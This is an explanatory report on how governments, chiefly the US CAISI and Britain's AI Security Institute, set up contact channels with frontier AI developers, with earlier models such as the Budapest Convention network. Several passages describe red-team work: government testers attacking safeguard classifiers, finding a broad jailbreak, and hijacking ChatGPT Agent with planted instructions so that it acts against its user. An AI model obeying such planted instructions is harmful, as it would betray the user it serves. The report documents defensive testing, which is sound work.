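# Government points of contact for frontier AI companies, and the companies' own liaison staff

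## What a point of contact does, and earlier examples

A government point of contact for AI companies is the office or officer that a government names for those companies to contact about a given kind of business. A liaison is a person or team, in a company or an agency, whose standing job is to maintain contact with the other side. Since 2023 several governments have set up such channels with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. One reason, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is that private companies hold most knowledge of frontier AI, whereas officials had direct knowledge of earlier emerging technologies because the US government funded and helped to develop them.

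Frontier developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Microsoft, which sells AI through its cloud business and also builds its own models; and xAI, which makes Grok. In Washington at least eight agencies have reason to talk to them:

- CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office and the companies' main contact from 2023 to May 2026. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took the name CAISSI in 2026.
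- The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects classified government systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency, much weakened by spring 2026.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office that coordinates cyber policy.
- The FBI, which investigates computer crime and foreign espionage.
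- The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. It evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.
- The Pentagon, which buys AI for the armed forces.
- The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for civilian agencies.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests frontier models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

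### Forms and purposes

A government can name an office or an individual officer as its point of contact. Austria, for example, gives foreign police the address of its Cybercrime Competence Center. An office outlasts its staff, though a caller may not know who will answer. Denmark named an officer in 2017, when it appointed an ambassador to the technology industry. Personal trust develops more easily with a named officer, but much of it is lost when the officer moves on.

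Lawmakers can also do the reverse and require companies to name a contact for officials. For electronic evidence, the European Union's Directive 2023/1544 requires online service providers to designate an establishment or appoint a legal representative to receive investigators' orders. Such a duty guarantees that officials have somewhere to send a question, but it depends on the company whether the person who receives it understands it or has permission to answer.

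The business that passes through these channels is of at least six kinds:

- Pre-deployment testing, the examination of a model by a government or other outsider before the public can use it. The company gives access and the testers give back results. Some of the test material is secret: CSET describes work by CAISI and the national laboratories that uses classified datasets to gauge chemical and biological risks.
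- Threat intelligence, meaning information about who is trying to steal or misuse models. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, divide it into strategic assessments of which states are after frontier models, operational accounts of particular campaigns, and tactical data such as the technical signature of an intrusion.
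- Incident warning, in either direction: a company reports that something has gone wrong, or an agency tells a company that it has an intruder.
- Crisis decisions, when someone has to choose quickly whether to cut off a model or alert the public. CSET would have the Department of Homeland Security lead the preparations, since it already coordinates the agencies responsible for each sector of critical infrastructure.
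- Policy dialogue about rules, standards and each side's plans.
- Purchasing, where contracting officers negotiate price, security requirements and terms of use.

One person can seldom serve all six, partly for practical reasons. Staffing a desk for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people on forty-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. A specialist who can interpret a biological test result is unlikely to know federal contracting law. Access to threat intelligence often requires a security clearance, which is official permission to see secrets, granted after a background check. Mitch and colleagues note that sharing intelligence through cleared staff limits how far it can spread inside the company. An employee may learn of a threat at a briefing but not be allowed to describe it to the engineers who would have to stop it.

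A point of contact's roles can also conflict. A company that finds an intruder in its network has good reason to call a government expert at once, but less reason if that expert also negotiates its contracts or could refer it for prosecution. The usual remedy is a firewall, a rule that the government may not use information given for one purpose, such as threat warning, for another, such as prosecution. Companies will be more likely to trust a firewall if separate offices handle the two purposes than if one official handles both.

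### Forty relationships or thirteen

If the work requires several agencies, a company has to deal with all of them or find one that will deal with the rest on its behalf. If each of the five companies above keeps up its own contact with each of the eight agencies, there are 5 × 8 = 40 relationships to maintain. If all business goes through an additional central office, each company and each agency needs only one link to it, and the number falls to 5 + 8 = 13, or to 12 if one of the eight agencies acts as the central office. A ninth agency, such as the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would add five relationships under the direct arrangement but only one through the central office. With a single company, adding a central office saves nothing, since eight direct relationships would become nine.

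Forty is the maximum, because not every company has business with every agency. But Mitch and colleagues report from their interviews that the number of agency contact points does create confusion, and they recommend that one federal agency take the lead in contact with AI developers. They cite an interview with one industry expert and a 2015 congressional study as evidence of the confusion, so it is hard to say how widespread it was.

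The most obvious drawback of a hub is delay. If the central office takes one working day to pass on a question and another to pass back the reply, something the NSA could settle in an hour takes two days, which may be far too long in an emergency.

The hub is also a single point of failure. If it loses its staff or its political backing, all forty pairs lose touch at once, whereas a direct relationship that lapses when an official resigns affects only one pair. By the time the hub fails, the companies may have let their other contacts lapse.

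The hardest problem is the hub's lack of authority over other agencies. An office in the Commerce Department can ask the NSA or the Pentagon for an answer but cannot order one, and its assurances to a company do not bind either of them. Once companies notice this, they will bypass the hub and contact whoever can decide, leaving the government with the thirteen links through the hub and many of the forty direct ones.

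Mitch and colleagues face this problem when they ask which agency should lead. They cite an OpenAI proposal that suggests CAISI, and add that CISA or the NSA may be better suited to intelligence-driven work, with trade-offs in scope and capability for each. The best hub for testing may therefore be a poor one for threat warnings.

### The round-the-clock contacts of the Budapest Convention

Police had a similar problem in the 1990s, when evidence on a computer abroad could disappear before an investigator found out whom to call. In 1998 the Group of Eight (now the G7) created a network of English-speaking contacts available at any hour, mainly to preserve data while lawyers prepared a formal request. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in 2001, then legally required its parties to maintain a similar network.

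Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation among prosecutors, describes how these contacts work in *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2024). Each country must designate a contact that is available 24/7, with trained and equipped staff. The contact gives technical advice, gets data preserved, and helps to collect evidence and locate suspects. If national law does not let it do some of these things itself, it must be able to have them done quickly by authorities that can. Each government decides where to place its contact, and some have two. A foreign investigator may then call either, and whichever one answers handles any follow-up within the country.

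Most governments chose the police as their point of contact. The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) counts 81 member countries with contacts in November 2025. The contacts included 68 in the police and 19 in prosecution services.

The treaty's secretariat checks the network with "ping" tests, in which it sends every contact a message and times the reply. In the test of 7 June 2023, according to the 2023 edition of the same Council of Europe presentation, 42 of 68 countries replied within an hour and 61 within a day, while the slowest took between three and six days. In the test of 19 February 2024, according to the 2024 edition, slightly fewer countries replied within an hour (38), but 62 replied within a day and all 68 within 30 hours. The 2024 test also produced corrected contact details for Sweden, Lithuania, Poland and Ghana, which is useful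 because out-of-date details would otherwise go unnoticed until someone urgently needed the contact.

A contact point may reply promptly and still be unable to provide the help requested. To obtain data it can use in court, a country normally has to request mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another. In 2014 a Council of Europe assessment found that only about half the countries that replied had contact points that could send or receive such requests. The American contact point could not, though it could facilitate them. The assessment also found a risk of disconnect in a number of countries between the contact point and the authority that carried out the requests. For instance, some contact points asked others to preserve data but never learned whether a formal request followed.

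Those requests took six to 24 months to answer, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a summary of the 2014 findings by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. Under the preservation rule that Chile's delegate described in the Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024), a provider there keeps the data for 90 days, with an extension of one month at most. If formal requests still take as long as they did in 2014, the data could lawfully be deleted two months before the fastest answer arrives.

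A contact point can work well and still be unfamiliar to many of the people it is meant to serve. The Council of Europe itself describes cooperation through the network as "expeditious, efficient, in real time and successful". In May 2024, for example, Spanish investigators asked the Philippine contact for subscriber information in a child exploitation case and received it in time. But in a survey of EU law enforcement officers for a 2023 report, which Eurojust cites, only a third said that their department had sent requests through the network. Another 40% did not know whether it had.

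The official who moderated the 2024 meeting also told members to assign dedicated people, available at all hours and with backup. Since the G7 and Interpol run their own networks for much the same purpose, the meeting recommended that a country in several networks consider using the same staff for all of them. TikTok, by contrast, divided the work among an outreach team, a response team for ordinary police requests and an emergency team that works round the clock.

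The treaty's Second Additional Protocol of 2022 tries to narrow the gap between answering a request and acting on it. In an emergency, contact points in countries that have adopted it can ask each other to obtain stored data from a service provider without a request for mutual legal assistance. Adoption has been gradual. The Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) welcomes two recent ratifications, urges the remaining members to follow, and asks them whether their contact points need more capacity for the new work. It also warns that the project funding much of the committee's activity will run out of money by January 2027.

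The lesson for a contact point with AI companies is to settle in advance which decisions the contact can make alone and how quickly it can reach the people who make the others. The police network shows that a rule and a regular test can get fast replies from dozens of governments. But the authority to act on a call had to be negotiated separately, and many members still lack part of that authority more than twenty years after the treaty opened for signature.

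### Denmark's ambassador to the technology industry

The Danish post had a much looser brief. Casper Klynge, a career diplomat who had worked in Afghanistan and Kosovo, became the first national ambassador to the technology industry in 2017. According to a Reuters interview published in Fortune as *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017), his task was to build direct ties with companies such as Facebook and Apple. In *Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard (2020) described a "diplomatic deficit" because large technology companies had come to matter as much to a small country as many states did, but its foreign service had no regular way of dealing with them.

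*The World's First Ambassador to the Tech Industry* (The New York Times, 2019) is the fullest account of the early years. Klynge had a staff of about eleven people, seven of them in California. It took him nine months to get a meeting with a senior executive at one of the largest companies, which he did not name. The executive complained about European regulation, said he had no time for the meeting and left, then called Klynge back to give him a company T-shirt and cap. After two years, Klynge had not met the heads of Facebook, Google or Apple.

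Klynge had more success at lower levels. He built relationships with junior employees, former staff, smaller competitors and civil society groups, and his team sent reports home on subjects such as cybersecurity and health data. He also spoke regularly with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. A Facebook spokesman said the company had needed several meetings to understand the role but now had a constructive dialogue with him. In 2018, after a terrorist killed a Danish citizen in Morocco, Klynge quickly reached people at Facebook and Google to get a video of the killing taken down.

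Most of this account comes from Klynge himself, so the embarrassing parts are easier to believe than the successes. Still, the video is a fair example of why a standing contact is useful, because he already knew whom to call.

Other governments also sent technology envoys. The World Economic Forum (2023) counted around 20 among more than 70 consulates in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the European Union opened an office there in September 2022. For *Tech diplomacy practice in the San Francisco Bay Area*, Ittelson and Rauchbauer (2023) interviewed 37 diplomats and company counterparts on behalf of DiploFoundation, a non-profit that studies diplomacy. They found that companies had widened their channels to governments since 2018, and that conversations once mainly about business and innovation now covered security, human rights and disinformation. Governments usually left their envoys some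 freedom to choose topics, which helps envoys look for new issues but leaves companies less sure what an envoy has the authority to discuss.

Klynge's successor, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, wrote in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Updating diplomacy* that access at headquarters takes time and effort, and is worthwhile when a government has a specific problem to solve. An envoy also needs to have something to offer. She later moved her base to Copenhagen, partly to work more closely with other EU members. The ministry's *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* quotes her as saying that relations with the American companies were by then mature enough for the team in California to handle from day to day.

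Denmark's bargaining power with technology companies is limited. Jovan Kurbalija, the director of DiploFoundation, told Euronews in 2024 that Denmark cannot negotiate AI rules with them, because that is the European Union's job. Klynge had argued that Denmark deserved attention because, as an EU member, it had a say in the bloc's rules on privacy, competition and tax. He often had to explain to executives that he did not work for Margrethe Vestager, the Danish politician who was then fining their companies billions of dollars as the EU's competition chief, and who probably worried them more than he did.

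A title eventually gets a contact a meeting with a company, but the outcome depends on what the contact can offer or withhold. An American agency starts from a stronger position than a Danish envoy if it has intelligence, testing expertise or contracts that companies want. An agency with none of these might get little more than a courtesy visit.

### Sector centres and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

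American cyber officials have had intelligence to offer for years, and their channels to industry are the nearest domestic model for AI. Companies in one sector can warn one another of attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), and the government can use it to reach them together. The information technology industry has one, the IT-ISAC. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA announced in 2021, is a government-led group of companies and agencies. CSET notes that the collaborative has held tabletop exercises on AI, in which participants talk through a simulated attack, and suggests that it could share more intelligence with frontier developers. Such exercises are good evidence that the two sides have met and rehearsed, but they do not show whether a real warning would reach the right engineer in time.

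An ISAC is a hub that belongs to the companies. CSET suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association that then had six leading AI companies as members, could play a similar part and act as a point of contact for national security agencies. Adding such a body to a lead agency would slightly increase the number of links. With five companies and eight other agencies, there would be five links between the companies and the association, one between the association and the lead agency, and eight between the lead agency and the other agencies. That makes 14 links, compared with 13 without the association. The lead agency would deal with one outside contact instead of five, but every message would cross three links, and companies would have to trust a body that includes their competitors with information about their own weaknesses.

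Mitch and colleagues are fairly discouraging about how well the existing channels have worked. They write that many federal platforms and forums were not widely used by industry or failed to improve the quality of threat information, and they cite a 2020 audit by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general, which found limited progress on information sharing in 2017 and 2018. Their interviewees said that what the government sent was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on. One complained that it contained too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few of the broader assessments that would help an executive decide how much to spend on security. More sharing can also do harm, because a security team that receives more information than it can process may miss something important.

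The audit predates the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and today's AI industry, so it is weak evidence about either. The complaint about relevance is more recent and comes from people the new channels would serve.

Companies hesitate to share details of a breach if doing so exposes them to legal trouble. Mitch and colleagues recommended that Congress update the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, then due to expire in September 2025, and make clear that its protections cover AI developers and weaknesses specific to AI.

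In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed an ISAC for AI. Mitch and colleagues support the idea if AI developers show strong demand for it, and suggest that it could begin as a special interest group inside the IT-ISAC. They would first hold a meeting where the companies say what information they need and the agencies say what they can share, collect or obtain from others. Given the unused platforms, the lesson I would take from the cyber channels is to find out what users want before building the channel. The meeting would also expose a difficulty early. Assessments of which states are trying to steal which models, and how hard they are trying, are likely to rest on secret sources, and agencies cannot simply send those assessments to a company whose staff have no clearances.

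## United States, 2023 to May 2026: one testing office as the main contact

American officials began with model testing, which requires less secret information than threat intelligence does. In November 2023, the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. NIST publishes guidelines and test methods but does not license or fine AI companies, so a company could show it a flawed model without disclosing the flaw to a regulator.

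The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It wanted the institute to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them, and give researchers places to study emerging risks. The institute was not yet the companies' point of contact, but private companies owned the most advanced models, so it would have to ask them for any model it wanted to examine before release.

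By May 2024 the institute had a base in the San Francisco Bay Area, which it planned to use for recruiting, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. On 29 August 2024 it announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could hold back a model without breaking the law.

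### The contact clause of National Security Memorandum 25

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, a presidential directive on AI that gave the institute a formal place among the other agencies. Section 3.3(c) of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the Commerce Department, acting through the institute, the "primary United States Government point of contact with private sector AI developers". The same sentence limits this role to facilitating voluntary testing of frontier models, before and after public release, for "safety, security, and trustworthiness".

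Under section 3.3(e)(iv), if the institute or another agency found that someone could use a model to do significant harm to public safety, the institute was also to be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending ways to reduce the risk. For example, an NSA analyst who discovered that a model could plan a damaging cyberattack would normally go to the institute, which would contact the company.

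Biden left a lot of testing with other agencies. The Energy Department led the assessment of nuclear risk, and the NSA was to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Any agency could still run its own tests on a model, even before its release, to decide whether to buy it. An agency that wanted to use a model for national security work was responsible for evaluating it for that use.

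Every agency that tested AI systems, or paid for such tests, had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. This partly made up for the institute's lack of authority over the other agencies.

The memorandum also gave the institute 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release, though meeting this deadline depended on the companies' cooperation. Biden left office three months before the deadline. The Trump administration has since repealed the memorandum, and the contact role is now based on a designation by the Commerce Secretary.

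### A new name and a longer list of tasks

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced that the institute would become CAISI. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and the new name dropped the word "safety". The institute kept its contact role, however. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) designates CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI systems.

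CAISI remained inside NIST and would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's list had also included the autonomy of AI systems and, where appropriate, risks to civil rights and privacy.

Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI has no equivalent of the memorandum's second contact clause, so after the repeal an agency with an alarming finding had no designated way to reach the developer. Lutnick also asked CAISI to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That role could conflict with CAISI's testing work if, for instance, it found a serious flaw in an American model while a foreign regulator was investigating the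 same product.

The office's third name, adopted in 2026, brought less change than the second. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives a mandate that repeats Lutnick's June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave CAISI much more to do. NIST, in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, counted seventeen taskings. That is also the number of recommendations naming the office in the text reproduced as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), although one of them, on building national security evaluations, appears twice in identical words. The plan explicitly puts CAISI in the lead on three:

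- evaluating frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers
- examining adversaries' AI systems for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence
- testing Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

On most of the other recommendations, CAISI assists another agency or shares the work. For example, the Department of Homeland Security leads on the proposed information sharing centre for AI, with help from CAISI and ONCD. CAISI is also to work with the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to help American developers protect their technology from hackers and disloyal insiders. That work brings CAISI close to threat intelligence, but no agency is named as the lead.

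CAISI's funding did not match its list of duties. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the office's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million. Congress had appropriated $10 million, and the rest was one year's share of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. IFP estimated that even a minimal version of the office, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. Jay Obernolte, a member of Congress who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, told FedScoop that it probably needs close to $100 million. Both had reason to give high estimates, since IFP was arguing for a larger CAISI and Obernolte for his own bill. But even IFP's lower figure is over 70% more than CAISI had.

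### From agreement to repair

Under the 2024 memoranda of understanding, the company gives the institute access to its models, both sides research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute suggests safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart, UK AISI. CAISI later renegotiated these agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed in May 2026 that both were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

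The company then provides the model, frequently in a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An ordinary version may refuse to help with a weapon, which tells the tester little about what the model could have explained. The tester can measure what the model is able to do without safeguards, and how much effort it takes to get past them when they are switched back on.

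Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) has the most detailed account of what a company gives government testers. Anthropic gave them several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, including prototypes it had not yet deployed. This defence system detects and blocks jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The testers could work with models at every level of protection, including none, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences.

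Anthropic also gave the testers documents on how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses it already knew about and exactly which requests its policies prohibited. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell at once whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to success. This access lets a small team find weaknesses faster, but a real attacker would have little of it, so a successful attack in testing does not show how easily an outsider could do the same.

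CAISI's own specialists do much of the unclassified testing. For risks that they know less about, they can call on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that the institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members came from:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Pentagon's digital and AI office
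- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. The agencies contribute expertise and technical facilities. Together they develop test methods and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. This work covers subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests of a company's model, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

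For the company, this arrangement is a working example of the hub described in the previous section. A biologist at a national laboratory and a cyber specialist at the NSA can both contribute to a test that the company arranged with CAISI. The arrangement depends on the other agencies being willing to lend people.

Classified testing is harder to route through a civilian office. If the test questions are secret, testers cannot type them into a model running on the company's ordinary servers. One solution is to move the model into a secure government facility, and Biden, in his memorandum, told the Energy Department to prepare the technical and legal means to do this for nuclear tests. Lutnick's designation gave CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations, but the May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. This made it easier for agencies with secret test material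 to work under CAISI's agreements.

CAISI shares its results with the company while testing is still under way. Anthropic described frequent technical meetings with the government teams, and daily communication during critical phases. The company then decides what to fix. NIST's announcements of the agreements mention no power to delay a release, so CAISI's influence depends on the quality of its findings and the company's willingness to act on them.

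Test results are also shared within the government. Biden's memorandum told the institute to send them to the national security adviser and other agencies, as well as to the developer. NIST gave "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities" as one purpose of the 2026 agreements. Its announcements do not mention a firewall between testing and enforcement, and Lutnick's statement says CAISI will collaborate regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. The bureau can penalise companies, while NIST has little power to do so.

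### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The best documented example of a quick repair is from July 2025 and involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to the product, used it to learn how the system worked, and later tested the released version.

CAISI's team found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities. The testers first thought that other protections in the product made both useless to an attacker. They then got past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack, in which planted instructions make an AI agent act against its user. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where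 the user had logged in. The demonstration attack worked about half the time.

CAISI reported the attacks to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the agent's weaknesses.

That speed depended on CAISI already working with people at OpenAI who understood the system and could get it changed, which avoided the delays of the police network. CAISI's mix of skills also mattered, because a conventional security team might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and a team that studied only AI models might not have found them.

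The case is weaker evidence for pre-deployment testing. CAISI had access before the launch, but OpenAI's account suggests that testers found the vulnerabilities later, when customers could already use the product. The one business day is the time from CAISI's report to the repair, and OpenAI does not say how long the flaws had existed. NIST later endorsed the account in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), referring to "concrete security improvements" at both companies. Both sides wanted the partnership to look useful, so they would have been less likely to publish a blog post about a case in which a company ignored a finding.

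After government testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than patching the single flaw. Anthropic credits the American and British teams together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement was due to CAISI.

### What the designation covers and leaves out

In December 2025 NIST described CAISI as the primary contact for "testing and research on frontier AI". In May 2026 the designation covered "testing, collaborative research and best practice development related to commercial AI systems". Neither version covers everything that a frontier developer might want to discuss with the federal government. For the kinds of business described in the previous section, CAISI's position in May 2026 was as follows.

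| Business | CAISI's position |
|---|---|
| Testing before and after release | Primary contact |
| Joint research and best practice | Primary contact |
| Threat intelligence | Outside the designation; one of several agencies that are to help companies protect their technology |
| Incident warning | Outside the designation; the 2024 memorandum had made it the main channel for findings about dangerous capabilities |
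| Crisis decisions | Outside the designation; helps to prepare standards for incident response |
| Policy dialogue | Voluntary standards and guidelines only |
| Purchasing | Outside the designation |

CAISI's designation as the "primary" contact leaves other agencies free to contact the companies themselves, and companies have no duty to contact CAISI at all. Purchases could also bypass CAISI, because the designation gave it no part in negotiating them. About a week before the agreements of May 2026, the Pentagon said it had arranged with seven AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

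Testing also does not reveal everything that officials might want to know about a company. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed that a government agency, such as the AI Safety Institute or CISA, regularly interview employees of frontier developers. They compared the idea to interviews in nuclear security and aviation. In one of their scenarios, a company uses a powerful model to speed up its own AI research, and some employees worry about national security but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. With regular interviews, an official would come to them. Wasil, Smith and colleagues also proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and auditors placed inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

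Interviews could uncover things that a test would miss, because a tester sees the model that a company chooses to provide, while an employee might describe one still in training or used only internally. But if interviews were voluntary, a company could decline them or send someone well rehearsed. A testing office that depends on the same company for access to models would also have reason to avoid difficult questions, which is an argument for having another agency conduct the interviews.

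The documents that defined the office's work (the memorandum's section on AI safety, Lutnick's designation and the Action Plan) contain no programme of regular employee interviews. The nearest thing in the memorandum is an instruction to the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to seek regular contact with AI companies, defence companies and investors to understand emerging capabilities that would affect national security. That instruction appears among measures to improve government purchasing. The technical meetings that Anthropic described are frequent, but they concern its safeguards and are part of a voluntary collaboration, so they are a poor substitute for confidential interviews with worried staff.

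### Five companies by May 2026

For twenty months OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with announced agreements, even though CAISI was officially the industry's primary contact for most of that time. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which gave it agreements with all five developers named in the previous section. Insurance Journal linked the announcement to growing alarm in Washington at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's new Mythos model. CAISI had been the official primary contact for eleven months by then, so the alarm may have contributed more to the new agreements than that designation did.

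The new agreements provide for evaluations before and after release and for joint research. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* focuses more on method, saying that the company and NIST would develop shared datasets and procedures for probing models for unexpected behaviour, potential misuse and ways they can fail. Microsoft signed an agreement with UK AISI at the same time. Google declined to comment on its agreement, and xAI did not immediately respond to Insurance Journal's questions.

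NIST also announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since August 2024, a respectable rate for an office of this size. The figure is hard to interpret because NIST did not break it down by company or separate tests done before release from those done after. If CAISI tested one model for both cyber and biological risks, it could have counted that as one evaluation or two. The total also does not show how many evaluations led a company to change anything.

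By this time the office had changed leaders several times. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director and formerly a technology adviser to Biden, had joined Anthropic. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the director's job after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. The agreements outlasted these changes, but by November 2026 CAISI again had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

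The Commerce Department removed details of the May agreements from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link to its announcement first produced an error message and later redirected to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

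## Britain and other governments, 2023 to 2026

Britain began building its channel to frontier AI companies several months before the United States did. It was in a weaker position because most of the companies whose models it wanted to test were American, and no British law required them to hand over a model.

In April 2023 the British government announced an AI Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of public money. By September it had renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and was calling it a "startup inside government", according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. The taskforce wanted its researchers to have the resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. In its first progress report, it argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for dangerous capabilities because AI companies would otherwise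 be "marking their own homework".

The taskforce hired from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety research groups. A tester who has worked at a developer knows what to ask for, and the developer's engineers are more likely to take the findings seriously. The taskforce said that its researchers had over 50 years of collective experience at the frontier of AI, about ten times the figure eleven weeks earlier, but this is an odd measure because five people with just over ten years each would reach it.

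The advisory board connected the taskforce to the rest of the government. Its members included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser for intelligence and defence, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The United States created a comparable link between its civilian testing office and its security agencies with the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024. The British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, after Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023.

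### Access without a law

UK AISI relies on developers agreeing to have their models tested. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release, as Stan wrote in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). In return, skilled testers try to break their safeguards at no charge. Anthropic, for example, strengthened its safeguards after British and American testers got past them. Companies may also have hoped that cooperation would make compulsory testing less likely, though they would have little reason to say so.

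The institute's budget also helps. Stan cites Bloomberg, which described the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Britain announced £100 million for the original taskforce, far more than CAISI's roughly $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, although the British sum was not for a single year.

In May 2024 the British government announced that the institute would open an office in San Francisco to recruit technical staff and work more closely with the developers there. Denmark's technology ambassador had placed most of his staff in California for a similar reason. A nearby office makes it easier for government staff to meet the engineers who run a model, but it doesn't give them a right to access the model.

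Britain also worked with the US government. In 2024 the two countries' institutes agreed to develop tests together, share information and exchange expert staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement that renewed this plan for CAISI and UK AISI. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, they undertook to improve understanding of the most advanced models and exchange "talent between the Institutes". Neither passage specifies which institute should test a new model first.

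By spring 2026 the White House was considering a plan, modelled on Britain's approach, for officials to review new models before release, according to a New York Times report summarised in Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026).

### Three agreements with developers

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which contains UK AISI, signed separate memoranda of understanding with three developers. The agreements cover much more than testing.

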